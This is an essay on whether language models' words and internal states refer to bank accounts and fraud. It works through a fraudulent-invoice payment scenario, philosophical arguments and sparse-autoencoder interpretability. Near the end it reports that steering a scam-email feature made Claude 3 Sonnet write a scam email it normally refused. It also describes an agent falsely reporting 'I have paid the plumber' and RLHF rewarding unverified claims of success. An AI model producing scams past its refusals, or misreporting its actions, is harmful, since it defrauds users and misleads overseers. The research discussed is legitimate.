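# Grounding of concepts like bank accounts and fraud in instruction-tuned language models

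## What grounding means, and what kind of thing a bank account is

Grounding is whatever connects a word, or a state inside a mind or a machine, to the things in the world that it is about. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris are about the same city in different ways. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether anything inside them is about cities or bank accounts. The question was mostly academic until developers began connecting these models to payment systems, where a model's output can move a customer's money.

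Suppose a plumber mends a customer's pipe and emails an invoice for 500 dollars. Before the customer opens it, a fraudster who has broken into the mailbox replaces the bank account number on the invoice with the number of an account he controls, leaving the other details correct. The customer then tells an AI assistant to pay the plumber.

### From predicted tokens to a transfer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and digits. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe the basic training in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Software cuts a text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model uses the vectors of the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters to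 make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable.

The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. Suppose the text runs "the bank froze his" and the next token is "account". If the model gave "account" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the penalty to about 1.39. The program repeats this across a good part of the written internet. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors close together, so "account" should lie nearer to "deposit" than to "coconut".

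At this stage the model only continues text. Given "Please pay the attached invoice", it may well write the next line of a business letter. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good replies, until the most likely continuation of a request is a reply that carries it out.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They choose prompts that could draw out bad answers, such as a factual question with one true answer, and have the model produce several outputs for each. Human workers rank the outputs by stated norms such as honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

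Predicting tokens doesn't move money by itself, so developers run the model in a loop with ordinary software, and people call the result an agent. The software adds a description of a function to the model's input, such as "send payment", with slots for the payee, the account number and the amount. When the customer asks for the plumber's invoice to be settled, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text with those slots filled in. A conventional program reads the text and passes the order to the bank, whose computers lower one recorded balance by 500 dollars while the receiving bank raises another. The program then adds "payment accepted" to the model's input as more tokens, and the model continues predicting from there. The model copies the account number from the invoice, so it can just as easily copy a fraudster's number.

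### Five senses of grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the grounding problem in 1990 with the example of a dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of shapes but will find only more strings of shapes, never the things the words refer to. Harnad raised this problem for programs that manipulate symbols by rule. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it also arises for systems that compute with vectors, and that the debate has suffered because people use "grounding" for five different connections. The definitions below are theirs, and the banking examples apply them.

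| Sense of grounding | What it connects | Example with a bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about | "The plumber's account" picks out one particular account at one particular bank |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and representations of perception and movement | "Bank account" calls up the look of a statement and the act of typing a PIN |
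| Relational | A word and other words | An account has a holder and a balance; an overdrawn account has a balance below zero |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of an expression, until they share one | The customer says "use my account", the assistant asks "current or savings?", and they settle on one |
| Epistemic | An expression and an entry in a store of information | The assistant looks up "plumber" among the customer's saved payees and finds a number |

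Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's problem. Each of the other four kinds ties one representation to another and leaves open how any of them comes to be about something. Epistemic grounding, such as a lookup in a database of payees, retrieves another string of digits, and something still has to make that string the plumber's number, even though the lookup can feel like contact with reality. Relational grounding also falls short because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent. For example, the complete books of an invented bank could balance to the cent without describing any real accounts.

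They leave one exception open. The meaning of "and" or "or" may consist entirely in its relations to other expressions, so a system that has learned those relations may have learned the whole meaning. A word like "overdraft" seems to fall somewhere between "or" and "dog". Much of our knowledge about overdrafts consists of rules and definitions, which text conveys fairly well. But a particular overdraft belongs to somebody, and definitions alone can't identify that person. Whether a language model's words ever refer to a particular overdraft remains in dispute.

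### A bank account as an institutional fact

A bank account, unlike a dog, would not exist if nobody had any rules about it. The philosopher John Searle used the term "institutional facts" for facts that hold because people and institutions treat them as holding. The rules behind them have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the example of a game in which kicking a ball into the net counts as a goal. In *The Social Ontology of Money*, Hindriks gives Searle's version for cash, in which a note that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

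The Y term carries rights and duties. A banknote lets its holder buy things and pay taxes, which the chemistry of the paper does not explain. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, stresses that such facts also depend on one another: a dollar bill presupposes the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and a contract presupposes property.

Accounts fit the formula less easily than cash, because it is unclear what the X is. Searle's first answer was a "blip on a computer disk". In the exchange published as *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), Barry Smith objected that the blip only represents money and cannot itself be spent. Searle conceded this but held that an institutional fact can outlive whatever created it, just as a promise still binds after the sound of the words has gone. On that reading, the X for a bank account is an act, such as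 signing the bank's terms and depositing cash. The Y is the bank's continuing obligation, and the context is a legal system that recognises banks and deposits.

Lawyers independently reached much the same view. An appeals court opinion on FindLaw cites the US Supreme Court's 1995 description of a bank account as "nothing more or less than a promise to pay". A Maryland court had already held in 1884, in *Carman v. President of the Franklin Bank* (on the site Hall Approved), that an ordinary deposit makes the bank a debtor and the customer its creditor. The case also shows how much can depend on facts that no ledger contains. A board of examiners had deposited the money it collected in its members' names as examiners. An 1882 statute then replaced the board, which changed who was entitled to act as examiners but not the names on the account. The bank paid the remaining $8,710.67 to the new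 members, and the old ones sued for it.

Everyday descriptions treat a bank account as a container for money. The Maryland Department of Labor, for example, tells consumers that a deposit account is a place to keep their money safely. This description is harmless until someone asks what a transfer does. A 500-dollar payment to someone at another bank changes two debts without moving any object. The customer's bank owes the customer 500 dollars less, and the recipient's bank owes the recipient 500 dollars more.

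Smith holds that a record only registers a debt, so erasing the record would not erase the debt. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021) follows Maurizio Ferraris, who holds that documents help to create social objects and keep them in existence. For a bank account, the two views differ little in practice, because a debt is hard to collect if no document or memory attests to it. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing money is. Some take electronic money to be an abstract object, like a position on a scale. Hindriks objects that abstract objects have no effects, whereas money plainly does, and considers instead that having money is a property of a person, a kind of social power. This matters for grounding because many theories of reference require some causal link between a representation and its object, and a person's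 power to pay can more readily have causes and effects than a point on an abstract scale can.

On any of these theories, nobody perceives a bank account. People see statements, screens and cards, and they infer the rest. Critics often object that language models have never seen or touched what they talk about. This objection has some force for coconuts, but people have never seen or touched a bank account either. Language may even matter more here than the senses do. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, argues that chimpanzees hunting together can form a social entity without language, but notes that institutional facts, in Searle's theory, require it. A system trained on contracts, statutes and complaint letters has had plenty of exposure to the language that institutions are made from. It may still lack a role in those institutions, since reading about creditors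 does not make it one. A bank's customer has such a role, holding rights against the bank and feeling the loss when the rent money is gone.

Engineers sometimes write Searle's formula directly into software. In one scenario from Cunha and colleagues, a program called Bob has the goal of getting a book, and the online shop has a rule under which the action "transfer" counts as "pay". When Bob makes the transfer, the seller's program registers a payment and Bob gets the book. Cunha and colleagues complain that in most such systems the status is only a label, so a program cannot infer the purpose of paying. This limitation matters in the case of the plumber's invoice, where sending 500 dollars to the fraudster counts as a transfer by every rule of the bank's software but does not ordinarily count as paying the plumber, to whom the customer still owes the money.

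### Fraud, and two identical payments

Common-law lawyers usually divide civil fraud into five elements: a false representation, knowledge that it is false, an intention that the victim act on it, the victim's reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The altered invoice has all five. The fraudster represents his own account as the plumber's, knows it is not, and intends the customer to pay into it. The customer relies on the account number and loses 500 dollars.

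The falsehood must also matter. A wrong postcode on the invoice would be untrue but harmless. Courts call this requirement materiality, and Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025) quotes the test, which is based on the effect on "the likely or actual behavior of the recipient". Whether a statement is material depends on what someone would do because of it, so it cannot be determined from the words alone.

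Some fraud statutes do not require a loss. The defendants in *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025) had won contracts from Pennsylvania's transport department and argued that they could not have committed wire fraud if the department got something of value for its money. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* lists the statutory elements as a scheme, the goal of obtaining money or property, and the use of false pretences. The defendants also claimed that the common law had always required economic loss, but the Court answered that the elements of common-law fraud had varied with the injury alleged. The lie must still be significant enough to affect the decision to enter the transaction, SCOTUSblog reports. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, too, an intention to make a gain or cause a loss is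 enough, even if no loss occurs. An assistant that waited for evidence of a loss before suspecting fraud would therefore be using the wrong test, and would suspect it too late to prevent the loss.

Banks also distinguish between unauthorised and authorised payments. If a thief steals a password and empties an account, the payment is unauthorised because the holder never approved it. In the plumber's case, the customer approves the payment. Banks in Britain call this an authorised push payment scam, "push" because the payer orders the money sent rather than letting the payee collect it. Every security check can succeed because the right customer has logged in, with enough money and a valid instruction. The customer is deceived only about the number. When an agent sends the order on the customer's behalf, whose approval it carries is a separate legal question.

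The same email, invoice and tool call could occur without a fraudster, identical to the last character. The plumber might have moved to a new bank last month and typed the new number on the invoice himself, in which case the payment would settle a debt rather than go to a thief. A language model computes its probabilities from the tokens in its input, so it would compute the same probabilities in both cases, however well it read the message. A human clerk with only the email couldn't tell the cases apart either, but the clerk can phone the plumber to check.

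To stop the payment for the right reason, an assistant would have to grasp several things that nobody has spelled out in the request:

- The number on the invoice is a claim that someone has made, and the bank account it designates may belong to a person other than the plumber.
- "Pay the plumber" sets the goal, and sending 500 dollars to whatever number appears on the page may fail to achieve it.
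- After a wrong transfer the customer is 500 dollars poorer, still owes the plumber, and may not get the money back.
- A number that differs from the one used for the plumber's last invoice is a reason for suspicion, even though the word "fraud" appears nowhere.
- The customer and the money are real, unlike those in an exercise.
- The check has to go through a channel that the fraudster does not control, such as a telephone number from an old invoice. Replying to the email would only reach the mailbox he has broken into.

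### The claim to be tested

One argument is that language models lack grounded concepts of accounts, frauds and losses, and therefore reason badly about actions that affect these things. Its conclusion is that the safeguards on such actions must be outside the model, in software limits, bank procedures and law.

Neither "therefore" necessarily follows. A spreadsheet adds up balances without error, and hardly anyone thinks it has a concept of money, so some competence can exist without grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are optimistic about grounding in language models, say that grounded internal states are probably not enough for understanding or knowledge. A model's words could refer to the plumber's account, and the model could still send the money elsewhere. The conclusion about safeguards could also be right even if the premise about grounding is wrong, since banks cap what clerks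 may send without a second signature even though clerks know what an account is.

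## Whether a language model's words refer to real accounts

A customer who asks a language model for an account balance might get the reply "Your account is overdrawn." A bank clerk who said this would be referring to a particular account, and the statement would be false if that account held 40 dollars. Philosophers disagree over whether the same words from a language model refer to anything, or only seem to because the reader supplies the meaning.

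The parts of the sentence raise different difficulties. "Account" names a kind of thing, and "overdrawn" names a condition it can be in. Both words appear very often in a model's training text. What "your" refers to depends on who is reading, so training text cannot settle it in advance. Most published arguments concern names and general words, so an argument can succeed for "overdrawn" without establishing a referent for "your account".

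### Arguments from having only text

Harnad aimed his argument of 1990, the one with the Chinese dictionary, at programs that manipulate symbols by rule. Extended to language models, it runs as follows:

1. A symbol that connects only to other symbols has no meaning except what an interpreter reads into it.
2. To escape this, a system must connect some of its symbols to things directly, through an ability to pick those things out with its senses.
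3. A model that learns only from text has no such ability.
4. So its words have no meaning of their own.

Harnad thought a word could be learned from other words, as long as those were grounded in the senses. In his example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. "Overdrawn" would have to be learned the same way, because nobody recognises an overdraft by sight. A balance below zero means owing the bank, and a child who has borrowed a toy and had to give it back knows something about owing. The model's chain of definitions ends in more text rather than in experience, as a customer's does.

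Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the second premise because, they argue, sensory representations need grounding too. They imagine a device that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict what comes next in the recording. This model would connect "overdrawn" with the sight of a red number on a bank statement, but it would still only be predicting recordings, much as a language model predicts text.

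Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a conclusion close to Harnad's in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange telegraph messages over an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. The argument behind the story has three steps:

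1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. The octopus and the language model have access only to the form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it, so neither of them can learn meaning.

Bender and Koller expected the castaways to detect the octopus when one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a version in which the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus still doesn't seem to be telling anyone anything about coconuts, however good its replies are.

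Suppose instead that the octopus is listening to a cable that carries a bank's messages, and has intercepted every message about one customer's deposits and payments since the account opened. It has no idea what money is, but by adding up the figures it could send "Your account is overdrawn" on the right day. The octopus can't encounter coconuts through a cable, but a complete run of bank messages contains nearly everything that determines a balance. The second premise is therefore less damaging for accounts than for coconuts. The first premise still holds, because the octopus is not trying to warn anyone about a debt.

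*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes a more exact argument, based on intention. The same expression can express different concepts and refer to different things on different occasions, so a speaker's intentions have to determine which interpretation is correct. For example, an editor could write "Your account is overdrawn" to tell a memoirist that a story is exaggerated, but when a bank clerk writes it, the clerk's intention to refer to a bank account rules out that reading. The paper argues that language models lack such intentions, so their outputs have no meanings.

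In a conversation about rent and a refused card, the surrounding words would also rule it out for any reader. A defender of the argument can reply that context is only evidence of what a speaker intends, so it can't settle the meaning if the speaker has no intentions. That reply assumes that intentions alone fix meaning, but the best-developed case for reference in language models starts from the premise that they don't.

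### Inheriting reference from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view in the philosophy of language that factors outside a speaker's head help to fix what the speaker's words refer to. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1970s. The argument can be put this way:

1. A word refers to whatever its history of use in a speech community leads back to. The speaker needs no experience of the thing and no true beliefs about it.
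2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
3. If the model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, its own uses of those words continue the histories.
4. So, if it belongs, its words refer.

The first premise rests on cases such as the following. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The only line he has ever read about Peano wrongly credited him with this theorem, which Gödel proved. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better, whereas the ants have said nothing.

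Deference to experts is a second mechanism of reference, which Putnam illustrates with elms and beeches. Many people can't tell the two trees apart, yet when one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, the remark is false. The person's word "beech" still means beeches, because ordinary speakers defer to people who know the difference. Banking vocabulary often depends on the same deference. A card payment that has not yet settled may reduce a customer's available balance before it reduces the ledger balance, and whether the account counts as overdrawn in the meantime depends on the bank's terms. A customer who has never heard of the distinction still uses "overdrawn" to mean whatever banks and courts mean by it.

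Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants' word "water" refers to that liquid, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Similarly, a Texan and a Queenslander may have much the same beliefs about dollars, but "I owe him 500 dollars" refers to US dollars in Houston and Australian dollars in Brisbane. A model's training text comes from both places. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this could leave the reference of their words indeterminate. They add that people face the same problem on a smaller scale.

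The third premise is the weak point, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models qualify. They think appearances favour the premise, since chatbots converse in ordinary ways. They also consider the objection that membership requires drawing the inferences other speakers draw, such as "this is a tree" from "this is an elm". Language models are good at learning such links between words, so that requirement should not exclude them.

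They distinguish a thick requirement on a speaker's intentions from a thin one. The thick requirement is that a word refers to whatever fits the speaker's substantive beliefs. Luke is a counterexample, since he intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem but ends up talking about Peano. The thin requirement is only that the speaker intends to use the word as other people do. Whether a model has even that intention depends on what counts as an intention.

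If the argument works, a model can use "account" and "overdrawn", and probably "Bank of England", with their usual meanings. But no history of use connects the training text to a particular customer's account, so the conversation has to supply that connection, for example through a balance that the bank's software has just returned. How that happens, and how it goes wrong, is a separate question about agents.

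Words can refer to a real account even when the program that printed them does not itself refer to anything. For decades, banks have used mail-merge programs to print sentences such as "Your account is overdrawn" above a customer's address. The letter is about that customer's account, though nobody thinks the program meant anything by it. The bank set up the program and is responsible for the letter. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers, as a speaker does.

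Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) ask whether language models resemble libraries, which pass on what people have written, or librarians, who have beliefs and can tell a visitor something new. They call the library view bibliotechnism and defend it against the objection that models produce sentences nobody has written before. They argue that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the older text it is based on, as the bank's letter inherits its meaning from the bank.

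New names are harder to explain on the library view. Suppose an assistant sorts a customer's payments and invents the label "the March leak" for four transactions that nobody had grouped together before. The assistant can't have inherited that use from earlier writers. Lederman and Mahowald observe that if the model had beliefs and intentions, these would explain how the new label refers to the transactions. On one theory of mind, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions exactly when attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald make no claims about consciousness or intelligence.

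The customer's use of the label "the March leak" could also explain how it refers to the four payments. Once the customer reads the label and asks how much the March leak cost, a person is using it for those payments. "Your account is overdrawn" doesn't need this explanation, because people already used those words and the bank supplies the account. The library view can explain that sentence without assuming the model has beliefs.

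### Meaning from a concept's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a concept's meaning depends mainly on its role among other concepts, and less on reference. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing, so reference can't be all there is to meaning. On their view, if the relations among a model's internal states resemble those among human concepts, the model has captured part of what those concepts mean.

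The word "overdrawn" fits this view well. An overdrawn account has a balance below zero, and its holder owes the bank money. The bank may charge a fee or refuse the next payment, and a large enough deposit brings the account out of overdraft. Someone who can draw these conclusions in unfamiliar cases has most of the concept. For example, if an account stands at minus 40 dollars and its holder deposits 100, a competent user of the word can say that the balance is now 60 dollars and the account is no longer overdrawn. A system that gets such cases right across many variations has learned something about overdrafts, even if it has no senses.

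Conceptual role can explain how a model knows what being overdrawn involves, but not which account the model is talking about or whether that account exists. Two customers could have the same balances and payment history at different banks. Every inference from "your account is overdrawn" would be the same for both, but the sentence would be about different accounts. A fictional character's account could have the same role too, even though it doesn't exist.

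### What training on approval selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer an argument about internal states as well as words. They first circulated it in 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. It borrows a theory of function from biology. Hearts make a thumping noise and also pump blood, but pumping is their function because it kept earlier animals alive and so explains why there are still hearts. In the same way, a state in the brain can have the function of carrying information about edges or predators. When it responds to something else, it has made a mistake. The argument for language models then goes:

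1. An internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if selection has preserved it for carrying that information.
2. People who deal with the world write the text that models learn from, so states shaped by that text carry information about the world at second hand.
3. Fine-tuning preserves states that help a model give accurate answers, and how the world is determines whether an answer is accurate.
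4. So some internal states of fine-tuned models are about the world.

They defend the second premise with the example of enriched uranium. Most people know about it only through testimony, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Few people have inspected a bank's ledger either. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because training only to continue text seems to give a model's internal states only the function of predicting tokens. RLHF adds a standard from outside the text whenever raters prefer true answers to false ones.

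Raters, however, reward the answers they approve of. If they approve a true answer with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*, an internal state that raises the model's chance of being right by *d* raises expected approval by *d*(*a* − *b*). Most raters know that an overdrawn account has a balance below zero, so for that claim *a* might be 0.9 and *b* 0.3. A state that makes the model right ten percentage points more often would then raise expected approval by six percentage points, and training would tend to preserve it.

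A rater who reads "Your account is overdrawn" usually has no ledger to check, and the customer in the training conversation may be invented. Without a ledger, *a* equals *b*, so the gain is zero however large *d* is, and training can select only for how the answer sounds. If the prompt includes a bank statement, the rater can compare the reply with it, and training will favour agreement with the document. This habit is useful most of the time, but the fraudster who altered the plumber's invoice relies on it.

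On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, a model that often gets facts wrong can still have states whose function is to track them, just as an animal that takes most rustles in the grass for predators still has states whose function is to detect predators. Their argument requires that accuracy made some difference during training, and they limit the claim to domains where tuning emphasised accuracy. General facts about banking probably meet this condition, but the balance of one customer's account does not if no rater could have checked it.

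They also treat helpfulness as depending on the world, since a helpful answer has to work when the user acts on it. But raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they may rate "I've sent the payment to the plumber" as helpful even if no payment was sent.

More tentatively, they suggest that text prediction alone may be enough in domains with strict rules. A model trained only on records of board games can develop states that track the position of the pieces, because tracking them helps it predict the next legal move. Bank statements are more like games than conversation in this respect. Each closing balance equals the opening balance plus credits minus debits, so a state that tracks the running total would help a model predict the next figure. But that state would be just as useful for predicting a made-up statement in an accounting textbook as a real one. Training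 of this kind could therefore give a state the function of tracking the balance on the page, but that is not enough for it to track what a bank owes.

### Bodies, cameras and payment systems

The same theory implies that reference requires neither embodiment nor multimodality (the ability to process images or sound as well as text), because text can carry the information and fine-tuning can select the states that carry it. Embodiment and multimodality are also not sufficient, because adding a new kind of input or output doesn't change what training selected the existing states for. A model that can read a photograph of a bank statement may still represent only patterns of pixels and their captions.

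Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the point about bodies with SayCan, a system that combined a language model with a robot. The model broke a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and separate software moved the robot. Nobody trained the model further on whether the robot succeeded, so on this theory the robot's movements added nothing to what the model's internal states were about. The same is true of an assistant connected to a payment system if its developers never trained it on the results of its transfers. The connection lets its outputs have large effects on real accounts but gives its internal states no new function.

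Developers can train a model on outcomes, as they do with recent robot models that learn to connect images, words, movements and success. A banking model would learn from whether its actions had reduced the right debt. Others go further than Coelho Mollo and Millière and hold that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. On that view, an agent that worked only with ledgers could meet the grounding requirement, provided the ledgers changed in response to its actions.

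The argument from accuracy covers reports, but agents also produce something like instructions. "Your account is overdrawn" is a report, and it is correct if it fits the world. A tool call that orders a transfer is more like an instruction, which succeeds if the world comes to fit it. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether training on the success of instructions could also ground a model's states. They are also unsure whether the bearer of the content in an agent would be the language model, the whole assembly of model, memory and tools, or some part of that assembly.

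A rival approach would define a state's function by what it does in use, regardless of its training history. A state that helps a bank's assistant report balances correctly could then be about balances even if no rater ever rewarded it for that. This would make reference easier to achieve, but it would also mean that the same state could be about something else when a different company deployed the model for a different purpose. That is an odd result for anyone who thinks content belongs to the model.

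### Different demands on grounding

Harnad has answered that Coelho Mollo and Millière miss the point. He agrees that words can pass meaning from one person to another, so someone who has never seen a zebra can learn about zebras from people who have. But readers can do this because they have grounded enough words in their own experience to understand the rest. That first grounding, he holds, can't come from other people's descriptions, because the reader would then have only words defined by other words, as in a dictionary.

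He asks how a system comes to understand its words. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes a state about one thing rather than another, and they deny that being about something requires understanding. Both could be right about overdrafts, since a model's state could have the function of tracking them even if the model understood nothing about being in debt. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature but understands nothing. This example counts against a theory of understanding but is less effective against a theory of reference, because a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature.

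Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the vector grounding problem unsolved.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks both camps picture reference too simply, as a line from one word to one thing. Nobody can inspect such a line in another person. We judge that people are talking about Paris when they can describe it, accept corrections, carry on the conversation and tell it apart from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. People build their profiles from perception and memory as well as from talk. A model can at most acquire a derivative profile, which training assembles from the traces that human practice has left in language.

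For the same reason, Rhee finds the phrase "trained only on form" misleading. A book understands nothing, but its marks are not random, because the people who wrote them were dealing with the world. Unlike a book, a language model produces new sentences to suit the context, so it needs some internal organisation that selects the right profile. In the customer's question, the right profile for "account" excludes email accounts and accounts of a holiday. It also lets the assistant revise its answer when the customer says, "No, I meant the joint account."

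This gives an observer something to test, unlike a bare appeal to the history of words. But a good profile can pick out the wrong object. After reading the altered invoice, an assistant could describe the payee's account consistently, distinguish it from the customer's other payees and answer follow-up questions, even though the account number belonged to the fraudster. The mistake would not show until someone brought in outside information, such as the number on last year's invoice.

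### When language helps to make the object

Most examples in this debate are coconuts, trees and apples, which would exist even if nobody had ever spoken. Accounts depend on rules and records that people mostly put into words, which seems to help the case that a model's words can refer to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that people acquire notions such as "democracy" and "university" mainly by learning social practices, without needing contact with a particular building or document, and "account" is a notion of the same kind.

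Deference to experts also settles more about banking terms than about the names of trees. Botanists can all be wrong about what an elm is. Bankers, legislators and judges can be wrong about a particular balance, but the contracts, statutes and judgments they write largely determine what counts as being overdrawn. A model trained on those documents has been trained on part of what makes the general term "overdrawn" apply.

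But the words that create and change accounts have their effect only when the right party uses them in the right setting. A bank that posts a debit changes what it owes, or at least what it acknowledges owing, while a novelist who writes the same line changes no account. Readers often can't tell from the text alone which of the two wrote it, and training data mix genuine records with sample statements, exercises and fiction. In Searle's formula, what the words count as depends on the context, which is the part a text most easily leaves out. Even a genuine ledger may omit it, as the bank's records did in the case of the Maryland examiners.

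The institutional character of bank accounts strengthens the case that a model's general words, such as "account", refer, but it doesn't help pick out one customer's account. If anything, a particular account is harder to pick out than a physical object such as a coconut, which a stranger can point at.

### Referring to a thing and reasoning about it

The externalist cases show that people can refer to things they know very little about. Luke refers to Peano even though the one thing he believes about him is false. Someone who refers to beeches may not be able to find one in a wood. If language models refer in the same way, "overdrawn" in a model's output could refer to the right condition even if the model subtracts a fee twice or treats a second overdraft as cancelling the first.

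Another possible error is a mismatch between what a model's words refer to and what the internal states behind them track. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of these states are partly alien, because training may select for features of the world that help with prediction or reward but don't match human categories. For example, the word "overdrawn" would refer to overdrafts because of how the community uses it, but the state that usually accompanies it might track customers who are about to complain. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal states to detect the mismatch.

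Competence can also exist without reference. The octopus on the bank's cable could report overdrafts on the right days, and a sceptic would still deny that it was talking about debts. The octopus would be more useful to the customer than Luke, who would be talking about the right account but might not know its balance.

An assistant whose words refer to real accounts may therefore still handle them badly. After sending the 500 dollars to the number on the altered invoice, it might report, "I have paid the plumber." If its words refer, the report is about the real plumber and is false, because he is still owed the money.

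## What models represent internally about fraud and money

When an assistant pays a fraudster's 500-dollar invoice, its output doesn't show whether the model internally represented the invoice as suspicious. Researchers can look for such a representation by recording the numbers a model computes as it processes a text and searching them for patterns that correlate with a concept. They have found patterns for scam emails, dozens of financial topics and reckless advice, but these findings don't show that a model can tell a false account number from a true one.

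### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

For each token, a language model keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model has far more concepts to represent than it has numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of these numbers, which researchers call a feature, and the directions overlap slightly so that many more of them fit.

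A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. The best-known example comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model that their employer, Anthropic, was selling at the time. Their autoencoder rewrites the model's activity at one token, the vector **x**, as a weighted sum of learned directions:

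**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **x̂** is the reconstruction, **b** is a constant vector, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and fᵢ(**x**) is a number that gives how active the feature is. The encoder computes that number as

fᵢ(**x**) = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **x** + cᵢ)

where **e**ᵢ is a learned vector of weights and cᵢ a learned constant. A feature's activity is therefore never negative, and for most features it is exactly zero. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following as small as possible, on average over a large sample of text:

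‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, so the autoencoder has to represent each token with few features, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Multiplying by the length of **d**ᵢ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the sum by making every fᵢ tiny and every direction long.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for bank transfers and (0.6, 0.8) for urgency, and the activity at some token is (2.2, 1.6). One unit of the transfer direction plus two units of urgency reproduces it exactly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. Dropping the transfer feature would leave a squared error of 1 and raise the loss to 1.2, so training would favour keeping it. With λ at 2, the loss is 6 with the transfer feature and 5 without it, so training would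 favour dropping it, and the list of features could then lack a concept that is present in the model.

The activity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how active its features are. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two newer designs that limit the number of active features in other ways. One keeps only the K most active features at each token, and the other sets any activity below a learned threshold to zero.

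To label a feature the autoencoder has found, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and work out what they have in common, often by asking another language model. They can then test the label by steering, which means holding the feature at a high or low value while the model generates text. If the label is right, the text should differ from the model's normal output in a way that fits the label. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

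### The scam-email feature

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so roughly 12 million were active at least once.

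Many features were more general than single words. The bridge feature was active on the Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek versions of the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features, such as one for security flaws in software, responded both to concrete cases and to general discussion.

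One feature in the largest autoencoder concerned scam emails. When announcing the research, Anthropic said that this feature is active when the model reads a scam email, and that it presumably helps the model recognise such emails and warn against answering them. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. The feature therefore influences behaviour, but strengthening it in this experiment produced a scam rather than a warning.

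The researchers had asked only for an email asking someone to send money, and the model's normal response was a refusal stating that this would be unethical and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason. But a plumber who emails an invoice is also asking someone to send money. The model evidently had a strong association between requests for money and fraud, but it was too broad to distinguish fraudulent requests from legitimate ones.

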